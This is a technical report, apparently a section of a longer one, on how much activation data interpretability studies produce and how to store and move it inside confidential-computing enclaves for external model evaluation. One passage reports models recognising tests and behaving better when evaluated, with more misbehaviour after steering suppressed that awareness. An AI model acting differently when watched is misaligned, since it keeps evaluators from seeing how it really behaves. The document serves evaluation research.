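# Memory and storage for activation-level interpretability inside secure enclaves

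## What is recorded, and what the enclave protects

Activation-level interpretability is the study of a language model through the numbers it computes between input and output. A secure enclave is a computer, or a protected part of one, whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. An enclave lets outside researchers study the internals of a valuable model when its owner is unwilling to give them a copy. Their programs run inside the enclave, next to the model, and most of what the programs record has to stay there too. For the largest models, the recordings can reach terabytes or even petabytes, and the hardware that keeps them secret also makes them slower to move and harder to store.

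### Activations and their uses

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by looking up a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) for each one. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of its own, then works on each token separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in. If x is a token's vector on entering a layer and x′ the same token's vector on leaving it, then, leaving out some rescaling steps:

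h = x + Attention(x, vectors of earlier tokens)

x′ = h + MLP(h)

The model keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream, and each layer only adds to it. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program picks the next token from those scores.

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. Researchers can record it at many points, and they usually choose the residual stream because every layer reads from it. A 1,000-token text passing through 60 layers produces 60,000 such vectors. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which the MLP at each layer consists of many parallel networks and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The router's choices are also worth recording.

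*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes the main ways researchers use model internals. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, trained on activations to detect whether a property is present, such as whether the model is representing a statement as false. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs, or suppresses one, and looks at how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a few active features from a very large dictionary, in the hope that a single feature will mean something to a human reader where a single number in the vector does not. Attribution estimates how much each internal component or feature contributed to a particular output, commonly using gradients, which measure how much the output would shift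 if that component changed slightly.

These methods need very different amounts of data. A modest set of contrasting prompts can be enough for a probe or a steering vector. A sparse autoencoder has to be trained on a very large set of activations, and gradient-based attribution has to keep the model's intermediate results in memory until the backward pass is finished.

### Why outsiders want this access, and why owners hesitate

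Evaluators sort access to a model into three levels. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as sending prompts and reading the output, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access covers all activations, gradients and logits, along with freedom to retrain the model. The paper argues that no amount of sampling covers the space of possible inputs, so the result of a black-box test depends heavily on the tester's skill at drawing out the model's capabilities.

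Better prompting also will not fix the problem that recent models sometimes recognise they are being tested and behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) collects the evidence. Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that puts activations into words, and found unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness the model stated in its reasoning. Anthropic later used a different tool, the Natural Language Autoencoder, and reported signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. The spread suggests that the exact rate depends a good deal on the instrument and the test, and probes can give false positives. Steering provides stronger evidence because it shows whether the internal state affects behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the relevant vectors in Mythos Preview and its earlier model Opus 4.6, some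 kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo Research is an evaluator and stands to gain from wider access, but nobody could have run the steering experiment through an ordinary chat interface.

Model owners also have concrete reasons to worry about leaks. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities alone can be enough to work out a model's internal width, and that activations and gradients make it easier to recover embedding layers or, in the worst case, weights. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe how developers restrict access for fear of leaks, leaving evaluators without the information they need. At the start of 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still described grey- and white-box access as "currently highly limited".

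Model owners have begun to open up to deep access by outside evaluators, in a form that needs no enclave. In September 2026 the leaders of frontier companies committed to hosting outside evaluators with access like that of employees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the commitment but warns that its value depends on how the companies carry it out. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that such arrangements can combine deeper access with stronger security controls. However, an embedded evaluator works on the company's own systems and has to trust the company with the test material. An enclave suits cases where the evaluator wants to keep its tests private and the owner wants more than a contract to stop the weights from leaving. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) reported that they knew of no external evaluator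 that had received a plain copy of frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret.

### What the proposals include, and what has run so far

The most specific list of proposed access comes from Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, summarise its design on behalf of Tinfoil, the company whose enclave platform Pour Demain used. The design gives the evaluator four instruments:

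- activation capture, which copies out vectors as the layers compute them
- steering
- expert-routing analysis, which tracks the experts that the router picks for each token
- input gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input

That list covers probes and steering. It covers attribution only in part, because gradients with respect to the input do not show which internal features mediated the effect. It does not mention training sparse autoencoders, although activation capture would supply the training data.

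*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes something similar, with a standard interface that gives evaluators analytical signals without the raw parameters and a checkpoint for everything that leaves. It judges the confidential hardware ready for production, but the interface is still a design that needs to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes the same gap between what secure auditing infrastructure is possible and what is in place.

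The pilots so far fit that description. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports a first trial in 2024, in which the privacy organisation OpenMined worked with staff of the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. They used GPT-2, a small public model, as a stand-in for Anthropic's own, and five rows of test data. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of machine time. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial with a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. The model answered private prompts, and nobody recorded activations. The pilot closest to interpretability is a Pour Demain test with GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. A tool from the UK AI Security Institute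 copied out activations layer by layer, and the protection made the run about a third slower than without it.

### How the enclave earns trust

An ordinary cloud server runs each customer's software in a virtual machine (VM), and whoever controls the server can read that VM's memory. In a confidential VM, the processor uses Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP to encrypt the memory with a key that no software on the host can read. The processor creates the key at start-up and destroys it at shutdown.

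This secrecy does little for the owner unless the owner can check what software is running inside the enclave, which attestation makes possible. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs the collected hashes with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in which each party, before sending anything, checks the signature, uses a random number it supplied to confirm that the report is fresh, and compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. The owner sends the weights only if everything matches. Cheating would require collusion between the cloud provider and the chip maker, or a flaw in the hardware or the approved software. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, is more skeptical. It considers confidential computing very difficult to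 use securely and says there is a lack of mature software for tying the release of secrets to attestation.

These measures protect the parties using the enclave from the machine's operator but not from each other, which is the more awkward problem for interpretability. Code that copies activations out of a running model sits in the same memory as the weights and could copy those too. The encryption hardware cannot allow one and block the other, so software has to enforce the separation. In the scheme of Trask and colleagues, both parties approve the code before it runs. Either may redact portions, provided that those portions call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This proved hard to achieve in full even for a plain benchmark. Google's serving code contained proprietary parts that would have taken too much work to replace, and AVERI, the participating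 auditing institute, accepted the set-up without being able to inspect everything.

### Four places for the data

An activation inside an enclave can sit in one of four places, and the protection is different in each.

Activations are first held in GPU memory. NVIDIA GPUs from the H100 onwards can start up in a confidential mode that blocks the host and other devices from reading protected memory. This mode relies on access control and does not encrypt the memory, so weights and activations are stored there unencrypted and calculations run at full speed. The memory chips are in the same package as the processor, out of reach of common snooping devices, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists sophisticated physical attacks among the threats that the design does not cover. A very large model runs on several GPUs, which constantly pass activations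 to each other. This traffic is unencrypted in eight-GPU machines of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but encrypted in the newer Blackwell generation.

From there the activation can move to the confidential VM's memory, which the CPU does keep encrypted. According to NVIDIA, the CPU blocks outside devices from that memory, so the GPU cannot write to it directly. Instead, the GPU encrypts the data and places it in a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the host can read but that holds only ciphertext. The driver inside the confidential VM retrieves the data, checks an authentication tag to confirm it is unaltered, and decrypts it with a key established with the GPU at start-up. Data going to the GPU follows the same steps in reverse. Blackwell GPUs can skip the buffer by encrypting on the connection itself if the CPU also supports it.

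Disk is the third place where data is stored. The host may own the drive and can delete its contents, but it can't read them, because software inside the enclave encrypts everything before writing it and keeps the keys only in protected memory. If the keys are lost at shutdown, the stored data becomes unreadable, which is a problem for any study that lasts longer than one session. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes one remedy, a key service that allows decryption only for enclaves that have passed attestation.

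The last place is outside the enclave, where the hardware does not protect data that has left in readable form. The only safeguard is the two parties' agreement on what may leave.

This arrangement is not much of a burden for a chatbot or a benchmark, because the inputs and outputs are text, which takes up little space. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote their design for that kind of use and put interpretability research out of scope. Activations are much larger. A token takes a few bytes as text, but its activation vector at a single layer takes 14,000 bytes if it has 7,000 numbers at two bytes each. Researchers would ordinarily copy such data to their own cluster and analyse it there. They cannot do that here, because the length of a raw activation reveals the model's width, and a large collection could reveal much more. Most of the data therefore has to stay in the first three places, and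 each of the four places has its own limit.

| Where the data sits | What protects it | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Access control; the contents are unencrypted | Capacity, which activations share with the weights and with stored attention data for earlier tokens |
| Confidential VM's memory | Encryption by the CPU | Speed of the encrypted link to the GPU |
| Encrypted disk | Encryption by software in the enclave | Writing speed, and keeping keys available between sessions |
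| Outside | Only the agreed rules on release | What the owner will let through |

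## Estimating how much data a study will produce

Because the recordings have to stay inside the enclave, researchers need a fair idea of their volume before the first run. For plain activations, the volume is the product of five numbers:

bytes = tokens × layers × recording sites per layer × width × bytes per number

### The five factors

Of the factors in the formula, the number of tokens varies the most, from a few hundred to billions depending on the method. A sparse autoencoder can only learn concepts that appear in its training data, and larger models encode more concepts and draw finer distinctions between them. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire reports from its own work on a trillion-parameter model that a model of that size needs billions of tokens, while tens of millions can be enough for a smaller one. The formula uses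 the number of tokens that researchers store, which can be much smaller than the number they train on. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 by training on the same activations repeatedly, with very little loss of quality.

Researchers also choose how many layers to record. One layer is often enough for a probe or a single sparse autoencoder, but tracing a computation through the whole model requires all of them.

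A recording site is a point within a layer where researchers copy out a vector, usually the residual stream after the MLP. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) also recorded the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP, for three sites per layer. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) used four, because it also trained transcoders, which are sparse replacements for the MLP and need its input as well as its output. Its model had 32 layers, which made 128 sites to train on.

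The width is the length of the vector, and the model's architecture determines it. Width can differ between sites. The residual stream and the MLP's output have the same width, but the vectors inside an MLP are often longer.

The last factor is precision. Most large models compute activations as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, while 32-bit numbers take four. Yeung (2026) points out in *How Small Can We Go?* that researchers can store a 16-bit model's activations in the same 16-bit format without losing anything. Converting them to 32-bit only doubles the file size. If the model ran in 32-bit, rounding its activations to 16-bit does change which features an autoencoder learns, although Yeung found that using a different random seed changes them much more.

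### A trillion-parameter example

Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good worked example because Goodfire has recorded its activations at scale. The model card on NVIDIA's *kimi k2 thinking* page lists about one trillion parameters, 61 layers and a width of 7,168. In every layer but one, the MLP has 384 experts, of which the router selects eight for each token, plus a shared expert that processes every token. Moonshot AI's later *Kimi K2.6* has the same shape, so the same arithmetic applies.

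For one site in 16-bit precision, the formula gives:

one token, one layer: 7,168 × 2 bytes = 14,336 bytes, or about 14 KB

3 billion tokens, one layer: about 43 TB

3 billion tokens, all 61 layers: about 2.6 PB

The middle line matches what Goodfire did when it recorded one layer over 3 billion tokens, roughly half of English Wikipedia. The compressed data took up about 33 TB on disk. If the raw values were 16-bit, compression saved a little under a quarter of the space. That helps, but it doesn't change what kind of storage a study needs.

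As text, the same 3 billion tokens take up only 12 GB at four bytes each, and their activations at one layer take up about 3,600 times as much. For their 8-billion-parameter Llama model, He and colleagues put the increase at 4,096-fold, from 2 bytes per token to 8 KB. (Kimi K2's vocabulary of 160,000 tokens is too large to number with two bytes.)

Recording the router's choices takes far less storage. For the example model, it means saving eight expert IDs per token in each of 60 layers. At two bytes each, that is 960 bytes per token, or about 0.1% of what the residual stream takes across all layers. Recording the activity inside the experts takes much more space, because each expert is 2,048 numbers wide internally and nine are active. One layer therefore produces 18,432 numbers per token, more than two and a half times the width of the residual stream.

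A model's parameter count is a poor guide to any of these volumes. Moonshot AI's newer model, *Kimi K3*, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as Kimi K2, but recording its whole residual stream takes only about one and a half times as much space per token. It has 93 layers, and its width is still 7,168. Most of the extra parameters are in additional experts, which do not widen the residual stream.

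### Volumes in published projects

Gemma Scope (2024) shows that a fairly small model can produce petabytes of data. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters and a few layers of a 27-billion-parameter one. They trained each autoencoder on 4 to 16 billion tokens, using more tokens for the largest dictionaries. Stored in 32-bit precision, the data came to about 20 pebibytes (PiB), or 22.5 PB, which Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* announcement compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

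We can also use these figures to check the formula. Gemma 2 9B has a width of 3,584, so storing 8 billion tokens at one site and layer should take 8 billion × 3,584 × 4 bytes, or 104 tebibytes (TiB). Lieberum and colleagues report about 100 TiB. Storing three sites in each of the model's 42 layers would take roughly 13 pebibytes (PiB).

Kimi K2 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B, but it is only twice as wide, and its residual stream across all layers contains about 2.9 times as many numbers per token. Gemma Scope's activations took up so much space because they covered 8 billion tokens at three sites in every layer and were stored in 32-bit. The same coverage of Kimi K2 would take about 21 PB in 16-bit or 42 PB in 32-bit.

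*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covered every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It recorded the same three sites as *Gemma Scope* and added transcoders throughout, as well as some tools that read several layers at once. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement, the work involved storing approximately 110 PB of data. The technical paper does not break this total down, so it is hard to tell how much is due to precision, the number of tokens or extra copies. The total is still the best available indication of how much storage full coverage of a model family requires.

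A cross-layer transcoder reads several layers together. It learns to reproduce the outputs of all the MLPs from their inputs, so every training example must contain both vectors at every layer for the same token. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source library for training these transcoders, cites hundreds of millions of tokens and typically several terabytes of storage. The largest model it covers has about a billion parameters. For Kimi K2, recording 300 million tokens at two sites in all 61 layers would take about 525 TB, which is twelve times the volume of Goodfire's recording for a tenth as many tokens.

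### What grows faster than the formula suggests

The formula assumes that each token adds a fixed amount of data, which is not true of attention patterns. An attention pattern is a table showing how strongly each token in a text draws on each earlier one, and every attention head in every layer produces its own. For a text of 100,000 tokens, each table has 10 billion entries, which *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) puts at 20 GB in 16-bit precision.

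It is easy to work out when attention patterns overtake the residual stream. For a single layer:

attention patterns = heads × length² × bytes per number

residual stream = length × width × bytes per number

The ratio of attention-pattern size to residual-stream size is heads × length / width. Kimi K2 has 64 heads and a width of 7,168, so the ratio is length / 112, and the attention patterns are larger for any text of more than 112 tokens, which is about a paragraph. Half of each pattern is empty because tokens cannot draw on later ones, and if the empty half is not stored, the threshold rises to about 224 tokens. For one text of 100,000 tokens, the full attention patterns across all heads and layers take 78 TB, while the residual stream takes 87 GB.

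Few people would want to save the full attention tables, and most serving software never builds them. Rosser and colleagues propose keeping only the strongest links between tokens. In reasoning traces of up to 10,000 tokens, their method discarded 97–99% of the links without changing the model's next two tokens. Two tokens is a weak test of whether the important links survived, and the test covered only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Changes in model design may help more. Kimi K3 uses conventional attention in only 24 of its 93 layers, and the others use a type that does not compare every pair of tokens.

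The gradient of one output with respect to the residual stream has the same shape as the activations, so saving both doubles the total, and each additional output needs its own set of gradients. For a 1,000-token prompt, the example model's residual stream takes 874 MB across all layers, as does each set of gradients. A researcher who wants to know what influenced each of 100 outputs would have 87 GB of gradients from a single prompt. Gradients with respect to the weights are larger still, since a full set contains one number per model parameter. In 16-bit precision, that is 2 TB per example.

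The formula also applies to reasoning models, but the number of tokens is easy to underestimate because the model can write thousands of them before it answers a short prompt. Running a benchmark can therefore generate more data than some autoencoder training sets contain. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) reports that the model used 140 million tokens to complete the company's standard set of benchmarks, more than any model before it. Recording one layer throughout would produce 2 TB, and recording all the layers would produce 122 TB.

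Running each problem several times increases the amount of data. Before their analysis, Rosser and colleagues ran 500 mathematics problems ten times each to find ten that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. If the example model did the same and wrote 10,000 tokens per answer, recording every layer for all 5,000 answers would take 44 TB, but recording only the answers to the ten chosen problems would take less than 1 TB. It therefore makes sense to save only the text at first and run the chosen answers back through the model later, as Goodfire did with text generated in advance.

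Recording a long conversation can produce duplicate data even if nobody reruns it. An AI agent that works in 50 steps of 2,000 tokens produces 100,000 tokens. If the software sends the whole history back to the model at each step and records activations for every token the model reads, it will record activations for 2.55 million tokens, over 25 times as many. Nearly all of these are duplicates, because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so adding later tokens doesn't change them, apart from small rounding differences.

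### Small studies

A probe trained on a few hundred prompts is at the small end of the scale. For example, a study might use 400 prompts averaging 200 tokens, half containing true statements and half false ones. A probe often needs only one vector per prompt, usually from the last token, where the model has processed the whole statement. At one layer this comes to 400 × 14,336 bytes, or 5.7 MB. Researchers seldom know in advance which layer will work best, but saving the last token's vector at all 61 layers takes only 350 MB.

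Keeping every token at every layer would bring the same study to 70 GB, which is 12,000 times as much as the smallest version with the same model and prompts. For small studies, choosing which vectors to keep can therefore reduce storage much more than any compression method could.

### Volumes by type of study

The volumes in this table come from applying the formula to the example model, with two bytes per number and no compression.

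| Study | Tokens recorded | What researchers save | Calculated volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, one layer | 400 | Residual stream at the last token of each prompt | 5.7 MB |
| Probe, choosing among layers | 400 | The same, at all 61 layers | 350 MB |
| Attribution for one output | 1,000 | Residual stream and one set of gradients, all layers | 1.7 GB |
| Close study of 400 prompts | 80,000 | Residual stream at every token, all layers | 70 GB |
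| Reasoning on a set of benchmarks | 140 million | Residual stream, one layer | 2 TB |
| Expert routing | 3 billion | The router's eight choices in each of 60 layers | 2.9 TB |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | 3 billion | Residual stream, one layer | 43 TB |
| Attention in one long text | 100,000 | Every head's pattern, all layers | 78 TB |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 300 million | MLP inputs and outputs, all layers | 525 TB |
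| Sparse autoencoders, all layers | 3 billion | Residual stream, all layers | 2.6 PB |
| Coverage like Gemma Scope's | 8 billion | Three sites, all layers | 21 PB |

### Common errors in sizing

Precision is the easiest factor to get wrong, because the software may set it without anyone noticing. According to Yeung, SAELens, a widely used library for training sparse autoencoders, stores activations in 32-bit by default, which doubles the 43 TB for one layer to 86 TB. Using 32-bit storage as the baseline also exaggerates the savings from compression. Yeung's 4-bit format is 7.9 times smaller than 32-bit storage, but only 4 times smaller than the 16-bit files that most studies could have used.

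Another mistake is to count layers but not the sites recorded in each layer. For the example model, a plan to "record all layers" could produce 2.6 PB or nearly 8 PB, depending on whether it covers one site per layer or three.

Padding can increase the data from a small study several times over. Simple scripts process texts in batches and pad the shorter ones with meaningless tokens so that all have the same length. If the 400 prompts average 200 tokens but the script pads them all to 1,000, saving everything takes 350 GB instead of 70 GB. Lieberum and colleagues left out padding and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Serving software of the kind Goodfire used avoids most of this waste by joining texts end to end.

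Splitting a model across GPUs can also duplicate the recorded data. Goodfire ran Kimi K2 Thinking on eight GPUs and warned that naively recording on each GPU yields either partial vectors or identical copies. Storing eight copies would increase 43 TB to 344 TB.

Metadata takes up little space, but researchers need it to look up the words that made a feature active. It records which text and position each activation came from. Goodfire had to reconstruct this information because its server mixed texts together and cut long ones into pieces. At a generous 32 bytes per token, the metadata for 3 billion tokens would come to 96 GB, or about 0.2% of the size of the activations at one layer.

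## Moving data between the GPU and the CPU side

If a large model runs at full speed and researchers record every layer, the activations fill the available GPU memory within minutes. To keep more, researchers have to copy the activations to the confidential VM's memory over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its GPUs. PCIe carries about 55 GB/s per GPU in current servers. In confidential mode, an ordinary program gets about a fifth of that speed. This is enough for many studies, but only if the program sends its data in large pieces, because the protection adds a fixed overhead to every copy and every command.

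### One copy, step by step

On an unprotected machine, a GPU delivers data by direct memory access. A program gives the GPU an address in the computer's memory, and the GPU writes there without involving the CPU. A GPU cannot write this way to a confidential VM's private memory, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains how AMD processors enforce this. A component called the IOMMU checks every memory access a device attempts and blocks it if the target page is private to a VM. Without this check, the host could instruct any device under its control to read or overwrite those pages.

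The GPU can still reach pages that the VM shares, so the data passes through the bounce buffer. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs the route by tracing the software of an H100. When activations leave the GPU, a copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, encrypts them and writes them into the buffer. NVIDIA's driver then uses the CPU to check them and decrypt them into private memory. Each copy engine has separate keys for the two directions, and a counter that advances with every message stops the host from passing off an old message as a new one.

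NVIDIA keeps the code for large copies closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer how it works from the keys it requested and its calls to OpenSSL, an encryption library. Asad and Grunseid (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They sent 8.25 GiB from a B200 GPU to the CPU side and counted 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 KB each, which matches the size of the driver's bounce buffer. A gigabyte of activations therefore crosses in about 1,900 pieces. They also found that GPU traffic never uses Linux's general-purpose bounce buffer, which serves the disk and the network, so tuning that buffer won't make GPU copies faster.

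The host sees only ciphertext, but it may be able to tell how much data is moving. Gu and colleagues found that the timing revealed the size of one kind of small transfer that the driver makes for its own purposes.

### Speed of large copies

Three companies that work on confidential computing published detailed measurements in 2026, all with Intel TDX on the CPU side. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested the B300, the RTX Pro 6000 and, to check the older Hopper generation, the H200. Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight B200s. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, used servers with eight B300s and eight H200s. All three companies have an interest in showing that the technology is usable, but they report a heavy loss of speed on this link, and their figures for large copies are similar.

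Most of these tests used a single CUDA context, the working state a program sets up on a GPU before using it.

| Test | Direction | Protection off | Protection on | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300, one context | GPU to CPU | 57.4 GB/s | 12.1 GB/s | Yin and Wang |
| B300, one context | CPU to GPU | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | Yin and Wang |
| B300, several processes | GPU to CPU | 57.4 GB/s | 40.0 GB/s | Yin and Wang |
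| H200, one context | GPU to CPU | 55.1 GB/s | 10.4 GB/s | Yin and Wang |
| B200, one context | GPU to CPU | not reported | 10.7 GB/s | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300, pinned memory | CPU to GPU | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s | Verma and Drean |
| B300, ordinary memory | CPU to GPU | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s | Verma and Drean |

Work that stays on the GPU hardly slows down. In Yin and Wang's tests, the protected B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed, and its memory ran at 91% of normal speed. The B300 figures come from single runs on borrowed hardware, so small differences mean little, but a fivefold drop is too large to be noise.

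In confidential mode, programs can't speed up transfers in the usual way, by running several at once in separate streams (queues of work within one context). On the RTX Pro 6000, Yin and Wang measured about 5 GB/s into the GPU however many streams they used. Opening more contexts raised the total from about 5 GB/s with one to about 35 GB/s with 24, or roughly 60% of the unprotected speed. On the B300, running several processes, each with its own context, recovered 62% to 70%. Yin and Wang attribute this to a limited supply of secure copy channels, which all the streams in a context share. They could not observe the channels directly, but NVIDIA's documentation gives the same shortage as the reason for its limit on the number of contexts.

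Adding CPU threads does not help either. In a test with a single context, Asad and Grunseid measured 10.2 GB/s into the GPU with one thread and with four, and only 5.4 GB/s with 16. They concluded that each GPU gets about one CPU core's worth of encryption at a time, and recommend spreading transfers across GPUs. But the limit seems to apply to each context, not to the GPU as a whole. A core in Asad and Grunseid's server can encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s, so the 35 to 40 GB/s that Yin and Wang got from one GPU must have occupied several cores.

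Faster encryption would probably not raise the maximum transfer rate much. When Yin and Wang turned off the CPU's special encryption instructions, two-way traffic fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, so those instructions are essential. But turning off only the widest and fastest versions reduced throughput by just 3.4%. NVIDIA's operations guide recommends OpenSSL 3.5 or later because it makes better use of newer CPU instructions. Upgrading is easy, but the 3.4% result suggests the gain may be small on an up-to-date machine.

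Encryption used to limit transfers more. In the early-access release for the H100, NVIDIA measured roughly 4 GB/s and attributed this to how fast the CPU could encrypt data. The H200, from the same GPU generation, now reaches 10 GB/s, so plans based on the older figure are too pessimistic.

Yin and Wang needed 5.2 seconds to create eight additional contexts and 3.9 seconds to close them, so a program should open them once and keep them open. They used this method to load a 59 GiB model, which took 287 seconds with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with eight contexts prepared in advance. Better loading software alone cut the time to 36 seconds. They did not try the method for recording, where the additional contexts would first need access to the activations that the model's own context had produced.

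Changing the type of memory may be simpler, and it takes little effort to try. Programmers usually choose pinned memory for fast transfers, because the operating system keeps it in one place and the GPU can access it directly. Confidential mode removes that direct access, and Verma and Drean found that ordinary memory was faster than pinned memory on a protected B300, at 15 GB/s. They don't know why, and they tested only copies into the GPU, whereas recording activations requires copies out of it.

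Asad and Grunseid also give a much lower figure for copies into the GPU, 3.5 GB/s, without describing the test behind it. Smaller copies could explain the difference from their 10 GB/s figure. In their own tests, 64 KB copies reached 1.9 GB/s and 256 KB copies reached 4.9 GB/s, so copies of a size between those would reach about 3.5 GB/s. The test program's memory handling could also explain it, since Verma and Drean's results for pinned memory ranged from 4 to 11 GB/s. About 10 GB/s per context is a reasonable assumption for large copies, but researchers should measure their own recording program before relying on that figure.

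### The fixed cost of a small copy

Published figures for the fixed cost of a small copy range from 3 to 330 microseconds (µs), because they measure different things.

The lowest figure, 3 to 6 µs, comes from Asad and Grunseid and covers only encryption setup. A complete copy takes much longer. They measured 0.13 GB/s for 4 KB copies, or about 31 µs per copy, and 1.86 GB/s for 64 KB copies, or about 35 µs. Yin and Wang timed complete 32-byte copies from the GPU to the CPU at 40 µs on Blackwell and 35 µs on the H200. Without protection, the Blackwell copies took 17 µs. Using 16 streams reduced that to 13 µs but made almost no difference with protection on.

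The 330 µs figure is Yin and Wang's estimate, inferred from timings inside the VM, of the setup time for copies into the GPU by vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. In the same test, copies that also reserved new memory took 1,389 µs on average, compared with 32 µs unprotected, but copies into memory that vLLM had already reserved took only 31 µs. So 330 µs can't be a fixed setup time for every copy. Yin and Wang modified vLLM to reuse memory, but it ran no faster, which leaves the cause of the delay unclear. For copying activations out of the GPU, 35 to 40 µs is the better estimate, as long as the program avoids whatever slows vLLM down.

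### Copies that make the program wait

Recording software normally relies on asynchronous copies, where the program requests a copy and carries on with other work while the GPU sends the data. Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode the same request holds up the program until the transfer has finished. Verma and Drean describe the same effect, and NVIDIA acknowledges in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* that many copies become "effectively synchronous".

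The wait matters even for a copy of a few bytes, because the CPU can't give the GPU its next task while it waits, and the GPU may sit idle. vLLM's default scheduler prepares the next step while the output of the previous one is still being copied. According to Yin and Wang, this saves about 3 ms per step on an unprotected B300 but adds about 4 ms per step in confidential mode, because the copies queue up anyway and the program still has the extra work of managing them.

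The remedy is to move the copy to a separate worker thread, so that the thread that controls the model never waits for it. Yin and Wang did this with about 30 lines of code. With 512 requests running at once on a B300, output rose from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 without protection. They lost access to the B300 before they could repeat the test, but the same method gave a 6% to 7% gain on an H200. A recording program could also use a worker thread, but this would not make the link faster, and the activations would have to stay in GPU memory until they were copied.

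### The cost of a command

The CPU also sends the GPU commands, and in confidential mode these take an encrypted path too. The most common command is a kernel launch, which starts one computation on the GPU. A model needs hundreds of launches to produce a single token. Asad and Grunseid found that a launch on one B200 took 3.5 µs without protection and 15.7 µs with it, a difference of about 12 µs. With eight GPUs in the same protected group, they reported about 31 µs per launch. Verma and Drean measured an increase from 7.4 to 26 µs on a B300 and found that most of it came from setup work before the encryption.

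A program can avoid most of these launches by recording a sequence of GPU operations as a CUDA graph and replaying it with one command. Eager mode instead issues each operation separately. Asad and Grunseid compared the two with a small test program that imitates a 36-layer model producing one token at a time, with about 181 launches per token.

| Mode | Protection off | Protection on | Slowdown |
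|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 2,644 µs per step | 6,358 µs per step | 2.41× |
| One graph for the whole step | 2,500 µs per step | 2,589 µs per step | 1.04× |

Both modes ran the same calculations, so nearly all of the slowdown in eager mode came from issuing commands. The slowdown was about 20 µs per launch, which suggests that 12 µs is a low estimate for programs that do more than launch kernels in a loop.

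The single-graph test is a best case, because real serving software often splits the graph at every attention layer. Asad and Grunseid estimate that vLLM still issued about 185 commands per step when it ran a 9-billion-parameter model. With protection on, that model ran 1.5 times slower, or 1.9 times slower in eager mode. Interpretability tools that run code between a model's layers often force eager mode, so they can incur the larger slowdown.

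### What the example model needs

Suppose that the example model, with 61 layers and a width of 7,168, processes 14,000 tokens per second on its eight GPUs, about the rate that Goodfire achieved. Recording the residual stream then requires:

one layer: 14,000 × 14,336 bytes = 0.2 GB/s

all 61 layers: 0.2 GB/s × 61 = 12.2 GB/s

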